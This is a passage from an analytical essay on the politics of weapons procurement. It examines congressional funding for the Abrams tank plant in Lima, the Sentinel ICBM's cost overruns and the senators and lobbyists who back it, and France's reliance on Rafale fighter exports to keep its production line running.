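The Army's comparison was also a little unfair to Congress, because it left out the value of the tanks. At $7.5 million each, 70 tanks a year for four years cost $2.1 billion, so the cost of "staying open" was mostly the tanks themselves. Congress spent much less than that, adding between $600 million and $900 million over the four budgets, depending on which figures for 2013 and 2014 are right. If a pause would have cost RAND's figure of $342 million, adding the money was cheaper as long as the upgraded tanks were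 worth more than 43 percent of what Congress paid for them at the lower total, or 62 percent at the higher. They may well have been, since the Army meant to upgrade older tanks eventually.

This calculation assumes that the plant would have closed without the extra money. By 2013 the Army thought that foreign orders alone would keep it open. The Lima plant was then building about five tanks a month for Saudi Arabia and four for Egypt, or 108 a year, well above the minimum of 70 that McHugh had given. But much of the work on Egypt's tanks took place near Cairo, and the Saudi orders alone came to only 60 a year. The Army's plan was plausible but left little margin. If the Army was right, the plant would have stayed open without the added money.

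### How suppliers build a majority

Lima's mayor, congressman and two senators wanted the plant to stay open, but they had far too few votes to pass a bill. The plant's suppliers were spread much more widely. General Dynamics counted more than 560 subcontractors in 2011, employing as many as 18,000 people, though some of them presumably also worked on other products. *Turner Leads 122 House Members in Support of Abrams Tank Funding* (Office of Congressman Mike Turner, 2013) put the number of suppliers at nearly 900, three-quarters of them small businesses. More than 200 suppliers, from districts in some 43 states, went to Washington to make their case (Defense Daily, *Abrams Tank Suppliers Bring Support For Production Line To Capitol Hill*).

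The tank funding is a clear case of concentrated benefits and spread costs. The $120 million for 2015 came to 80 cents for each of 150 million taxpayers. Lima's mayor estimated that the plant was worth about $100 million a year to the local economy.

House members from states with a large role in tank production were much more likely to sign the 2013 letter. Fifteen of Ohio's 16 members signed, all except Speaker John Boehner. So did 11 of 14 from Michigan, where General Dynamics has its tank division's headquarters, and 11 of 18 from Pennsylvania, which had more than 40 suppliers. Across the three states, 77 percent of House members signed, compared with 22 percent in the rest of the country.

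Even so, 122 signatures is far short of the 218 votes needed in the House, as were the 173 on an earlier letter in 2012. The supporters could succeed without a majority who cared about tanks because Turner chaired the House subcommittee responsible for them and Senator Rob Portman of Ohio sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. Both could help put the money into a very large defense bill. A member with no tank supplier at home would then have had to oppose the whole bill or challenge colleagues over a tiny part of it.

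Jim Jordan, the Republican whose district included the plant, said that "my job is to represent the 4th Congressional District", but also insisted that national defense was the reason for the vote. Both could be true, and one letter isn't enough to determine whether the contracts caused the support.

Political scientists have tried to do so with many votes at once. They usually compare members' votes with the military work in their districts or states, while allowing for the members' general political views. Richard Fleisher did this in 1985 for Senate votes on the B-1 bomber, and James Lindsay in 1990 for votes on strategic weapons. Both found that members' political views predicted their votes better than local economic benefits did.

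These results probably understate the influence of contracts. A district with many arms workers may elect a hawk because of those jobs, in which case controlling for the member's hawkishness removes part of the contracts' effect. Floor votes also don't show what members do in committee, where most of the Abrams money came from.

Influence can also run in the other direction, if members of the defense committees bring contracts home. Thomas Carsey and Barry Rundquist (1999) followed states over time to see whether contracts or committee seats came first, and found that each helped to produce the other. A representative from a tank-making area seeks a seat on the committee, and the seat then helps to keep the tanks in production.

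### Could a closed line have reopened?

The defenders' best argument was about skills. The 2013 letter warned that industry could not be turned on and off "like a light switch", and that a break in production would hurt the skilled workforce and drive many small companies out of business. Congressman Mike Turner's office added that 21 percent of the suppliers would have to requalify after a break. Lima's mayor, David Berger, predicted that a temporary shutdown would become permanent.

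Congress had considered a similar problem after the Cold War. Lussier (1993), writing for the Congressional Budget Office, compared mothballing the tank industry with building a few tanks a year or converting old ones. The Army estimated at the time that a five-year closure would cost more than $500 million and restarting another $1.1 billion. The budget office thought restarting would take six years. The Lexington Institute, a think tank that receives money from defense contractors, repeated these figures in *Shutting Down Army Tank Plant May Be A Bad Idea*. It added that the Army's forecasts of low demand in the 1990s had proved wrong.

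Steven Grundman, a former Pentagon official for industrial affairs, replied that people inside the defense industry tend to think their skills are rarer than they are. Kearney's study supported this view, finding only a few skills unique to combat vehicles, such as armor welding, which Kearney thought training could preserve. Few suppliers were in real danger, mostly makers of transmissions and infrared sights, and the Army could help those directly, a much more targeted policy than buying whole tanks. The Army invested in the fragile suppliers and also bought 12 extra tanks, one a month, to preserve skills at Lima.

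In early 2016 the Army changed its position and asked for $558 million for the Abrams. Major General Neil Thurgood said the main reason was to preserve the country's ability to make tanks (*Ohio Wins Again in Army's Budget for More M1 Abrams Tanks*). Mac Thornberry, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had already pointed to the crisis in Ukraine as evidence that Congress had been right. But Congress had passed three of the four additions before Russia seized Crimea in 2014, so the crisis can't have been the original reason for them.

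Orders recovered. The 2019 budget paid for 135 upgraded tanks, and the Lexington Institute expected Lima's workforce, which had fallen to 400, to pass 1,000 again. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Poland ordered 250 Abrams tanks and Romania 54. The first Polish tanks arrived in January 2025, and General Dynamics expected to deliver the last by the end of 2026 (Soha's *Mỹ giao toàn bộ 250 xe tăng M1A2 Abrams SEPv3*).

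This history helps the defenders, but less than it first appears to. Poland waited almost three years for its first tanks from a line that had stayed open. Restarting a closed line would presumably have taken longer, and in 2022 that delay would have mattered. But Lima expanded again after losing more than two-thirds of the 1,250 workers it had in 2009. A skilled workforce can evidently shrink a great deal and recover, although nobody knows whether Lima's could have recovered from zero.

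The money also did not preserve everything its supporters intended. The tanks for Poland are rebuilt old ones, and the United States is now trying to resume building tanks from scratch. Although the final assembly line stayed open, the wider supply base is weak. Military Times (2025) reported GAO's findings that Army and Marine vehicles suffered from long lead times, too few manufacturers, strained sole suppliers and a shortage of skilled technicians. According to GAO, the cost of maintaining each Abrams nearly doubled between 2015 and 2023.

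In *Why The Army Is Wrong About Closing Its Only Tank Plant*, the Lexington Institute also correctly predicted that the Army would cancel its planned new troop carrier, and it expected the Army to depend on the Abrams for decades. The Army had planned to start upgrading to a new Abrams in 2017, but that tank did not arrive on schedule. In January 2026 the Army showed a prototype of a different successor, the M1E3, and hoped to begin production about a year after tests that summer and fall (Defense Daily's *Army To Begin Testing M1E3 Abrams This Summer*). Soha later reported that difficulties had delayed the prototypes.

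In November 2026 Allison Transmission, which works in one of the trades Kearney had called fragile, won a $67 million contract to supply transmissions for the Army's 2027 Abrams orders (Singsit (2026), in *Allison wins $67m US Army contract for Abrams tank transmissions*). But the M1E3 prototype uses a transmission from SAPA and an engine from Caterpillar. If the Army keeps that design, some of the suppliers that Congress paid to preserve won't make those parts for the next tank.

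### Jobs per million dollars

Members of Congress defended the plant partly because of its jobs. *The Employment Impacts of Cuts to Federal Spending* (Peltier, 2025) gives the latest estimates from Brown University's Costs of War project of how many jobs tanks create. They come from an input-output model, a large table of what each industry buys from every other. For $1 million of government spending on tanks, the model estimates how many people the tank makers employ and how many more jobs their purchases of steel, electronics and other parts support.

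| Spending | Jobs per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Tanks and armored vehicles | 3.89 |
| All federal defense spending | 4.83 |
| New infrastructure | 7.49 |
| Health care | 8.87 |
| Education | 13.16 |

At these rates, $120 million of government spending supports about 470 jobs if it goes to tanks and about 1,580 if it goes to education. The data are for 2023, so the numbers for 2015 would differ somewhat. Peltier's main explanations for the difference are that military spending goes more to equipment than to people, and that more of it leaves the country.

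Pay explains part of the difference, since the same money hires fewer people at higher wages. An earlier comparison in Truthout put military pay and benefits 20 to 24 percent above those in education, health care and clean energy. Raising the military figure by 24 percent to adjust for this brings it to about 6 jobs, still less than half the figure for education. The model also counts a part-time job the same as a full-time one, which probably inflates the figures for schools and home care.

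A more serious objection is that input-output models assume new jobs go to people who are out of work. When unemployment is low, many of the new teachers or welders would leave other jobs, so the country would gain fewer jobs than the table shows. The models also assume that the next million dollars will create as many jobs as the average million. Both problems affect every row, so they cast more doubt on the totals than on the ranking.

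The ranking is good evidence that tanks are a poor way to create jobs nationally, but it doesn't show whether the country needs the tanks. It also would not have persuaded many people in Lima, where a laid-off armor welder could not easily become a teacher and the new teaching jobs might have been in another state.

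## The Sentinel missile and the states that host it

The Air Force strongly supports its new nuclear missile, Sentinel, whereas the Army told Congress that it had enough tanks. Critics think Sentinel has survived because of the companies that build the missiles and the senators from the states that host them. Since the military has not objected, critics need other evidence of this influence, such as signs that Congress stopped the Pentagon from considering something cheaper.

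### What Sentinel replaces and what it costs

Sentinel will replace the Minuteman III, a later version of the missile that Kennedy's advisers argued over in 1961. The United States keeps 400 Minuteman IIIs on alert in silos in Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming, Colorado and Nebraska. The missile entered service in 1970. Its original intended life was 10 years, according to GAO, and the Air Force has since replaced many of its parts. In 2014 the Air Force compared extending the Minuteman III's life again with building a new missile, and chose the new missile, which is supposed to serve until 2075. It plans to buy 659 Sentinels, including 25 for development and testing, to keep 400 deployed (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2025).

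Published prices for Sentinel vary widely, partly because they cover different things.

| Date of estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $78 billion | Developing and building the system, in 2020 dollars |
| 2020 | $95.8 billion | The same, with expected inflation |
| 2020 | $264 billion | Building and operating it for its whole life, with expected inflation |
| July 2024 | $141 billion | Developing and building it, after the cost review |
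| 2024 | $315 billion | Its whole life |

The often-quoted 81 percent increase is the rise from $78 billion to $141 billion. The cost per missile, for 659 missiles, rose from $118 million to about $214 million, including a share of the silos and cables.

An increase of this size triggers the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which requires a review when a weapon's unit cost rises sharply. After the most serious kind of overrun, the program ends unless the defense secretary certifies that the weapon is essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative exists. The Air Force reported such an overrun, of at least 37 percent, in January 2024. Six months later the Pentagon raised the figure to 81 percent but still certified Sentinel. It also withdrew Milestone B, the program's 2020 approval to enter full development.

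Most of the cost increase came from work on the ground. The Air Force had assumed that it could refurbish the old silos and reuse their copper cables. Korda and Knight-Boyle, critics of the program who work at the Federation of American Scientists, recount in *The Two-Hundred Billion Dollar Boondoggle* (2025) that officials later admitted they had not known enough about this part of the project in 2020 to estimate its cost well. The Air Force now plans to dig new silos, which its *Delivering deterrence* defends as safer and more predictable than rebuilding 450 structures that are each different and more than 50 years old. A new environmental review will run until spring 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*.

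In September 2026 General Dale White, who oversees the Sentinel program, told reporters about its cost, "I don't think we're anywhere near a number right now", though he expected it to stay within the range already discussed (Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026)). The Air Force hoped to regain Milestone B approval in December and to have the first missiles in service in the early 2030s.

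In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), GAO was less confident. Programmers had written about 18 percent of the software, and only four of 15 critical technologies were mature. The Air Force has moved the first flight up from March 2028 to June 2027, mainly by choosing an easier test in which the missile takes off from an open pad. The first launch from a silo will not come until spring 2030.

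### The host states and their senators

When the first missiles arrived in the 1960s, the government paved dirt roads, rebuilt bridges and upgraded telephone and power lines in the rural areas around the missile bases (Responsible Statecraft's *Firing nuclear missiles from the pork barrel*). The bases are still major employers in nearby towns.

In the 1990s, after the Clinton administration considered eliminating ICBMs, senators from Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming and Utah formed the Senate ICBM Coalition. Utah has no missile fields, but it has the air base that supports the missiles and Northrop Grumman's main Sentinel campus. Eight senators from both parties signed the coalition's *The Enduring Value of America's ICBMs* (2016), which argues that the missiles deter Russia, China and North Korea and acknowledges the senators' "strong local interests". Jon Tester of Montana, who chaired the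 Senate subcommittee on defense spending, promised voters he would push for Sentinel to use as much Montana labor as possible.

The coalition has often lost arguments over how many missiles to deploy. It defended a force of 500 under Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and one of 450 in 2009 (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Inconsistency*), but the country now deploys 400. The coalition then helped make 400 the minimum, and every annual defense act since the one for 2017 has barred the Air Force from deploying fewer ICBMs.

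The legal minimum rules out one obvious way to make the old missiles last, which is to retire some and use them for spare parts and test launches, but it doesn't require a new missile. Planners also have to meet the minimum even if a smaller force would deter just as well.

An updated Minuteman would serve the host towns for as long as it lasted, because they only need the Air Force to keep some kind of missile at the nearby bases. The contractor, Northrop Grumman, needs the Air Force to buy a new one.

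### One contractor and 275 lobbyists

In 2018 the Air Force limited the competition for Sentinel to Boeing and Northrop Grumman. That same year Northrop bought Orbital ATK, one of only two independent American makers of large solid rocket motors, which every ICBM needs. The Federal Trade Commission allowed the purchase on condition that Northrop supply rival missile companies too. Boeing still withdrew in 2019, and its chief executive complained that Northrop had delayed an agreement on motors until it was too late to prepare a competitive price. That left Northrop as the only bidder, and a senior Pentagon official later told Congress that there had effectively been no competition.

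Because Northrop was the only bidder, no other company gains by telling Congress it could do the job for less. Northrop would also be very hard to replace now. On November 25, 2026, the FTC partly lifted its conditions on the motor business, though Northrop must still supply competitors with the larger motors (Defense Daily's *FTC Reduced Duffey's Advised SRM Diameter Minimum in Modified Consent Decree*).

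The most detailed account of the industry's political spending is *Inside the ICBM Lobby*, by the Quincy Institute, which opposes Sentinel. According to Quincy, Northrop and its ten largest Sentinel subcontractors donated $87 million to congressional candidates over the four election cycles from 2018 to 2024, and spent $226 million on lobbying. The 11 firms employed 275 lobbyists, most of whom had previously worked in government.

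These sums cover all the firms' business, and Quincy acknowledges that not all the lobbyists work on ICBMs. General Dynamics, which had the most lobbyists (72), also makes the Abrams tank. The coalition's senators received about $443,000, or half of one percent of the donations. Common Dreams reports more than $3 million for the same senators and period, which would still be under 4 percent. Senators whose voters depend on a missile base probably don't need donations to support it.

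The same article reports that the contractors gave money to 413 of the 435 House members in 2024. Because nearly every member received money, receiving it can't explain why some support the missile and others oppose it, though the amounts might.

Large spending on lobbying also does not prove that the lobbying works. Suppose the contractors expect a profit of 10 percent on $141 billion, or about $14 billion. Even if all $226 million had gone to promote Sentinel, the lobbying would pay for itself if it raised the program's chance of survival by 1.6 percentage points. Companies therefore have good reason to lobby even for a program that would almost certainly have survived anyway.

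Hiring former members of Congress and their staff gives contractors access that donations may not. Northrop's lobbyists in 2024 included Bud Cramer, a former congressman who had served on the House subcommittee for defense spending, and Cramer's former chief of staff. Jon Kyl, a former senator, lobbied for Northrop and later co-chaired the commission that advised Congress on nuclear forces in 2023. Congress therefore took advice on the missile from someone its manufacturer had paid, although Kyl had opposed nuclear arms control for his entire career and the job probably didn't create those views.

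### The claim of 10,000 jobs

When Northrop Grumman became the only supplier, it said that developing Sentinel would create about 10,000 jobs. In 2026 it reported a nationwide workforce of more than 10,000 and over 500 partner companies. Nearly 5,000 of those workers are its own employees (Utah Business, 2026), so the rest presumably work for suppliers and builders.

The job total is believable. The Air Force requested $4.1 billion for Sentinel's development in 2026. By Peltier's estimate of the average number of jobs per dollar of defense spending, that would support about 20,000 jobs, including those at suppliers and their suppliers. But the number of new jobs is smaller because, as with tanks, some of these workers would otherwise have had other work, and extending the Minuteman's service life would also have required engineers.

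The local figures are harder to check. Utah's government claimed "up to 2,250 jobs" over 20 years, but the state and Northrop have kept their subsidy agreement secret, including the number of jobs Northrop must create to keep the full subsidy. Cancelling Sentinel would not end the jobs at the missile bases unless the country also gave up its existing missiles or let them wear out.

### Does the country need land-based missiles?

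William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina, a nuclear policy analyst, argue in *The Button* that the United States is much more likely to stumble into a nuclear war than to suffer a surprise attack. ICBMs add to that danger because they sit in fixed silos that Russia can target. If warning systems showed an attack coming, a president would have only minutes to decide whether to launch the missiles or risk losing them, and could not recall them after launch.

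Perry and Collina count three major false alarms in the United States and two in Russia. In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused a warning that 220 Soviet missiles were on the way, and then 2,200. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was about to call the president when officials found that the alarm was false.

Opponents add that the United States could deter an attack without ICBMs, because its missile submarines are very hard to find and their missiles are now about as accurate as ICBMs. But this also weakens the argument about accidents. If the submarines would survive an attack, a president has no need to launch ICBMs on an uncertain warning. The danger of accident then depends on whether a president under pressure would recognize that there is no need to launch.

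Supporters argue that the silos themselves protect the United States, because an enemy that wanted to disarm it would have to attack 450 separate targets deep inside the country. At two warheads per silo, that would take 900 warheads. Without the silos, the enemy could concentrate on the submarine and bomber bases and on finding the submarines at sea. Supporters also see ICBMs as insurance in case a rival learns to track submarines. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said in February 2026 that replacing Minuteman was "not optional" (Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won't arrive until year's end* (2026)). One of his predecessors, General George Lee Butler, said in 2015 that the country should have given up land-based missiles long ago.

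China has strengthened the supporters' case by building up its nuclear forces, including hundreds of new silos. American planners now have to think about deterring two large nuclear powers at once. In 2023 the Strategic Posture Commission, which Kyl co-chaired, endorsed Sentinel and proposed that the Air Force consider putting several warheads on each missile and basing some missiles on trucks. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, so it no longer restricts adding warheads.

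It is less clear that China's buildup calls for a new ICBM in particular. American missiles fired at China from their present silos would have to fly over Russia, which might think it was under attack. Submarines can fire from other directions. Each Minuteman III also now carries one warhead but can carry up to three. The Air Force chose a new missile in 2014, years before the scale of China's program became clear, so China is a reason to continue with Sentinel but wasn't the original reason for it.

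Most of the arguments for ICBMs would apply equally to an updated Minuteman, as Steve Fetter, a nuclear policy scholar, pointed out in 2019 and again in War on the Rocks' *Forced Into the Right Decision?*. He concedes that extending the Minuteman would also have required some of the expensive work on silos, but has little doubt that it would have cost much less than Sentinel through the 2030s. The old missiles can't last forever, so the disagreement is largely about when to replace them and how many to replace.

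### The options Congress kept from being studied

Donations and lobbying are evidence of interest and access. To show that the lobby also changed the outcome, critics need cases in which the coalition blocked a smaller or cheaper force that officials favored, or kept officials from examining one.

The best example comes from 2013, when the Pentagon began to consider a large cut in ICBMs after a government review concluded that the United States could deter its enemies with a third fewer deployed nuclear weapons. By law, the Pentagon first had to study the environmental effects of closing silos. Coalition senators added language to the defense bill that blocked the study. They later boasted that when officials looked for a way around the ban, pressure from the coalition "forced the department to back off" (Federation of American Scientists' *Removing Arbitrary Deployment Quotas for Nuclear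 Force Posture*).

The Pentagon did drop the idea. The United States reduced its deployed missiles to 400 but kept all 450 silos. Sentinel's plans still include 450 silos, 50 more than the number of missiles on alert, probably in part because the study was blocked.

The Air Force had said it could keep the Minuteman III until 2040, but a coalition amendment to the 2007 defense act set the date at 2030, which made a replacement seem urgent ten years sooner.

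Critics of Sentinel in the House have repeatedly tried to reopen the question.

| Year | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Commission an independent study of keeping Minuteman to 2050, and delay its replacement | 164 | 264 |
| 2021 | Keep Minuteman to 2040 and pause its replacement for a year | 118 | 299 |
| 2022 | Stop funding Sentinel and extend Minuteman | 118 | 309 |
| 2025 | Postpone $1.5 billion for Sentinel (committee vote only) | 25 | 30 |

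Korda and Knight-Boyle say that dozens of lobbyists helped to defeat the 2019 proposal for a study. The lobbying may have helped, but the study would also have delayed the new missile, which gave the missile's supporters another reason to vote no. The coalition's four states had only seven House members at the time, far too few to account for a margin of 100. Gould (2021) reported that 96 Democrats joined the Republicans in voting no in 2021. The committee vote in 2025 was much closer, but it came after the cost overrun, so members may have been responding to the price.

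The Air Force also narrowed the choice. Its 2014 comparison of keeping the Minuteman III with building a new missile assumed that the country would keep the same number of missiles until 2075. The Minuteman III could not last that long in those numbers, so the cost of keeping it had to include a new missile later. On that basis, the two options cost about the same. A comparison that ended in 2050 would probably have favored the Minuteman III.

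After choosing Sentinel, the Air Force did not make the upgrades that would have kept Minuteman going until 2043. Officials then told the Carnegie Endowment (2022), which was studying the alternatives for the Pentagon, that extending Minuteman was no longer realistic, and Carnegie lacked the time and classified data to check. Keeping the old missile has since proved more feasible than officials claimed. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) found that, because Sentinel is late, the Air Force may have to operate Minuteman until 2050. The Air Force insists that this is maintenance and not a true life extension, and GAO warns that parts may run short.

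The coalition probably preserved more silos than the Pentagon would have chosen, and its allies made it harder to find out whether Minuteman could last. That doesn't show that the government would have cancelled Sentinel without them, since the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all supported it. Obama is the president whose support is most in doubt without the coalition's pressure. Its senators used their votes on New START, which needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, to press for a promise to modernize or replace the ICBMs. But senators from outside the coalition, including Kyl, made similar demands. The best evidence of what Obama would have done without the coalition would be internal records of those negotiations, similar to the White House memos on the first Minuteman.

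## France's Rafale fighter and the need to export

The United States can develop Sentinel without exporting it, but France has a much smaller defense budget and counts on foreign buyers to help keep its Rafale fighter in production. Dassault Aviation builds the Rafale for the French air force and navy, which use it for everything from air defense to nuclear missions. No other country bought it until 2015, but foreign governments now account for most orders.

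### Fixed costs and a small home market

Designing a fighter costs about as much for a fleet of 200 as for a fleet of 400. Suppose, for illustration, that development costs €20 billion and each aircraft costs €80 million to build.

| Aircraft built | Development cost per aircraft | Building cost per aircraft | Total per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | €100 million | €80 million | €180 million |
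| 400 | €50 million | €80 million | €130 million |

If France needs 200 aircraft and foreign buyers take another 200 at the full price, France saves €10 billion. In practice it may save much less. French companies owe the state a royalty when they export weapons that it paid to develop, but the royalties are modest, according to *Le soutien aux exportations de matériel militaire* (2023), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court. The main companies dispute how the ministry calculates the royalties and are reluctant to pay.

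American companies need foreign customers less because their home market is so large. DeVore and Jones (2011), in *U.S. National Defense Acquisition and Budgetary Policy in an International Perspective*, put American spending on military research and development at 15 times that of France or Britain. They concluded that a country that wants to be as independent as possible in weapons has to export freely and subsidize its exports generously.

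A production line also has a minimum rate, below which it cannot keep its skilled workers and suppliers. Charles Edelstenne, who then ran Dassault, told the French parliament's defense committee that the minimum for the Rafale was one a month (Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Charles Edelstenne, président-directeur général de Dassault aviation* (2011)), which in practice means 11 a year. Dassault gains from this figure, although Edelstenne's successor, Éric Trappier, said the defense ministry had confirmed it.

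France was planning a fleet of 286 Rafales at the time. If each aircraft lasts 30 to 40 years, maintaining a fleet of that size takes only seven to ten new ones a year. French orders alone would be too few to keep the production line open indefinitely, even if no government cut the budget.

### Buying early, then betting on exports

Dassault lost a sale to Morocco in the late 2000s, and Edelstenne said this left the company with no foreign prospects. The defense ministry had already agreed with the manufacturers that production would not fall below one aircraft a month. It had also planned to take one fewer Rafale for every two that Dassault exported. The budget was based on some exports, and when they did not come, the ministry had to take French aircraft earlier than planned, at an extra cost of €800 million.

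This is unusually direct evidence that a government timed its purchases to suit a factory. But France only bought its aircraft sooner, and its total order stayed at 180. Philippe Vitel, a member of the committee, asked what would happen once the armed forces had everything they needed. Edelstenne replied that this was a distant problem. At 11 a year, the aircraft already on order would take eight years to build, and the rest of the planned 286 would take another ten.

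The next government could not afford to keep buying at that rate. Its military budget law for 2014 to 2019 assumed that Dassault would build 66 Rafales, or 11 a year, and that France would take only 26 of them, so foreign buyers would have to take the other 40. Laurent Collet-Billon, the head of arms procurement, later explained that the law worked only if France received no Rafales between May 2016 and the end of 2019 (Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Laurent Collet-Billon, délégué général pour l'armement* (2015)). As a result, one squadron due to get Rafales in 2014 would have to wait until after 2021, according to testimony at another Assemblée nationale hearing.

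Trappier called the law a bet for both the state and the industry. If the bet failed, the state could either end the program or pay for one aircraft a month itself (Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Éric Trappier* (2013)). He also insisted that the aircraft met a military need. The navy, for example, was about to retire the old jets on its aircraft carrier.

The planners had expected two export contracts by the end of 2014, but none came, and the ministry had to renegotiate the deadline with Dassault. In early 2015, Egypt ordered 24 Rafales. Qatar signed soon afterward, and India announced it would buy 36. The Egyptian and Indian aircraft alone came to 60, well above the 40 the law required. Collet-Billon told the committee that the exports had hung over the budget like a sword of Damocles.

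### Aircraft diverted from the French air force

Egypt wanted its first aircraft quickly, so France sent it six Rafales that were being built for the French air force. The last replacements arrived in 2018, three years late. France later sold 24 used Rafales to Greece and Croatia. The Cour des comptes expected the air force to have at most 117 Rafales in 2025, instead of the 129 promised in the budget law, and 159 in 2030, instead of 185. In July 2022 the air force's chief told the Assemblée nationale that the Rafale fleet was no larger than it had been in 2016.

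Exports also took up training time. In 2018 the air force spent about 3,000 flying hours, 27 percent of its Rafale total, teaching Indian, Qatari and Egyptian pilots, so French pilots qualified late. The auditors also heard that the armed forces had sometimes received equipment they considered unsuitable, such as a warship, because the manufacturer needed a product that foreign customers would want.

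French officials say the armed forces get cheaper and better equipment in return. The auditors found that nobody had measured these benefits or the costs. Collet-Billon himself expected exports to lower the Rafale's price only slightly, because large savings require very long production runs. He cited the American F-16, which cost about €30 million by the 4,300th aircraft.

Exports left the French air force with fewer fighters than it had been promised, whereas a manufacturer's interests in Ohio brought the US Army more tanks than it had asked for. The need to export affected when France bought Rafales, but it probably added more weapons to other countries' forces than to France's.

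### How neighbors may respond

An export can also lead the buyer's neighbors to arm. Governments often help buyers with cheap credit, and the French state had guaranteed more than €17 billion of military export contracts when the auditors reported. In the worked example of Richardson's equations, each state settled at 20 units of arms. If credit makes arms less of a burden for state A, and its fatigue, *a*, falls from 1 to 0.8, A settles at about 27 units and its rival at about 24, although neither has become more hostile.

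France's sale of Rafales to India may have prompted Pakistan to buy fighters too. In December 2021 Pakistan's interior minister, Sheikh Rashid Ahmed, said the country had bought 25 Chinese J-10Cs in response to India's Rafales. But Pakistan had been discussing the J-10 with China for more than a decade, so the Rafales may only have hastened the purchase or provided a convenient reason for it. India also had its own reasons to buy. Hindustan Times' *Rafale M carries out maiden landing, take-off on INS Vikrant* reports that the Indian air force is trying to keep at least 30 combat squadrons, although its approved strength is 42.5.

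DeVore and Jones warn that careless exports can fuel regional arms races. They also found no convincing evidence that other countries set their military budgets by following American ones, so a given sale may not provoke a response.

### Economic and strategic motives

Edelstenne told the committee in 2011 that selling a fighter was a highly political act that depended on relations between the two states. This explanation was convenient for his company, which had not exported any Rafales, but it may still be true.

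Some researchers have studied who sells arms to whom to infer sellers' motives. Anders Akerman and Anna Seim (2014) examined the arms trade from 1950 to 2007 and found that countries with very different political systems were less likely to trade arms with each other during the Cold War, but not after it. This fits the idea that sellers became more commercial. But Vincenzo Bove, Claudio Deiana and Roberto Nisticò (2018) found that countries export more arms to states whose oil they depend on, which fits a wish to keep oil suppliers stable rather than a factory's need for orders. Neither study directly tests whether governments sell more when their production lines are short of work.

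*Arms and the state* (Perlo-Freeman 2024) summarizes earlier research that found that foreign policy, concern for the defense industry and corporate interests all drive American, British and French arms exports. Perlo-Freeman works for a group that campaigns against the arms trade, but this conclusion is less one-sided than one might expect. It also fits the Rafale. France needed to sell 40 aircraft by 2019 because of the production line, and politics is probably much of the reason Egypt and Qatar bought them.

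### Paying for independence

France argues that arms exports pay for its independence, and that independence is itself a security aim. Edelstenne (2012) described the Rafale as a tool of sovereignty that lets France act and decide for itself. Despite its criticisms, the Cour des comptes accepts that France cannot keep an independent arms industry without exports.

France has good reason to worry about depending on foreign suppliers. American law controls the re-export of weapons that contain American parts, and each of the largest French defense companies applies for 800 to 1,000 American licenses a year. The United States and Germany have blocked French sales by refusing licenses. A country that imported its fighters would give their makers even more control. According to DeVore and Jones, foreign buyers see American export decisions as restrictive and unpredictable, but countries that build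 their own weapons pay considerably more and may have to accept weaker forces.

Exports can also limit a country's freedom in foreign policy. France agreed to sell amphibious assault ships to Russia, but after Russia seized Crimea, France joined the arms embargo and cancelled the sale, which cost the state more than €400 million. Losses like this give governments a reason to hesitate before cancelling.

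Judging roughly by the minimum production rate, independence required about 40 exports between 2014 and 2019. In 2025 Dassault delivered 26 Rafales, 15 of them to foreign customers (Chomsky, in *Dassault Aviation reports rising Rafale production, export-led orders and ongoing aircraft upgrades*). The 11 that went to France were enough to meet the old minimum without exports. Foreign sales still help pay for new versions of the aircraft and protect the production line against future French cuts. But the need to keep the line open no longer explains the size of the export program, which now looks more like an ordinary commercial success.

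### Rearmament since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave European governments a strong security reason to buy weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that military spending in Europe, including Russia, rose 17 percent in 2024, to $693 billion. France's latest update to its budget law adds €36 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Theatrum Belli's *Avion de combat du futur*.

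By mid-2025 customers had ordered 533 Rafales, 323 of them for export (Aerospace Facts' *Dassault reports on first half of 2025*). Most of the export orders came before Russia's invasion of Ukraine or within weeks of it, so the war did not create the demand. The largest export order was for 80 aircraft, placed by the United Arab Emirates in December 2021. Rearmament has mainly made it less likely that France will again have to rescue the production line.

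| Date | Rafales still to deliver to France | Rafales still to export | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 56 | 164 | 220 |
| End of 2025 | 45 | 175 | 220 |
| Mid-2026 | 43 | 165 | 208 |

The figures in the last row come from Dassault Aviation's *2026 Half-Year Financial Report* (2026), and those in the other two rows come from its *Deliveries, order intakes and backlog in number of new aircraft*. Dassault plans to deliver 28 Rafales in 2026 (Wilder, *Dassault 1H Revenue Nears €4.2B; Falcon Sales Rebound*, 2026). At that rate, the remaining orders would take more than seven years to deliver.

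France has also asked to postpone delivery of 20 of its own Rafales from 2031 and 2032 to 2033 and 2034. In 2011 it was taking aircraft early to keep the factory busy, but it can now wait. The new dates match the planned arrival of an improved version, the F5, which may be the reason for the delay.

Export success could leave Dassault needing even more orders to keep a larger production line busy. Trappier has said that Dassault is preparing to build four Rafales a month and would consider five if orders justified it, according to AASSDN's *Dassault Aviation envisage de produire jusqu'à cinq Rafale par mois*. At four a month, or 44 a year, the present orders would last less than five years. Dassault won no new Rafale orders in the first half of 2026. Dassault could slow production again, as the Lima plant did, but its workers and suppliers would then have the same reasons as those in Ohio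 to press for more work.

India and Ukraine are the main prospective buyers. In July 2026 France and Ukraine agreed on a plan for Ukraine to acquire 16 Rafales. India is negotiating for 114, at a cost of about $36 billion, and hopes to sign by March 2027 (Indian Defense News' *Safran To Retain Critical M88 Engine Technology* (2026)). France would supply only 18 complete aircraft, and India would build the other 96 at 12 a year. The sale would help to pay for development, and French factories would keep making the most critical engine parts. But it would provide much less work for the assembly line in France than an ordinary export order of the same size.

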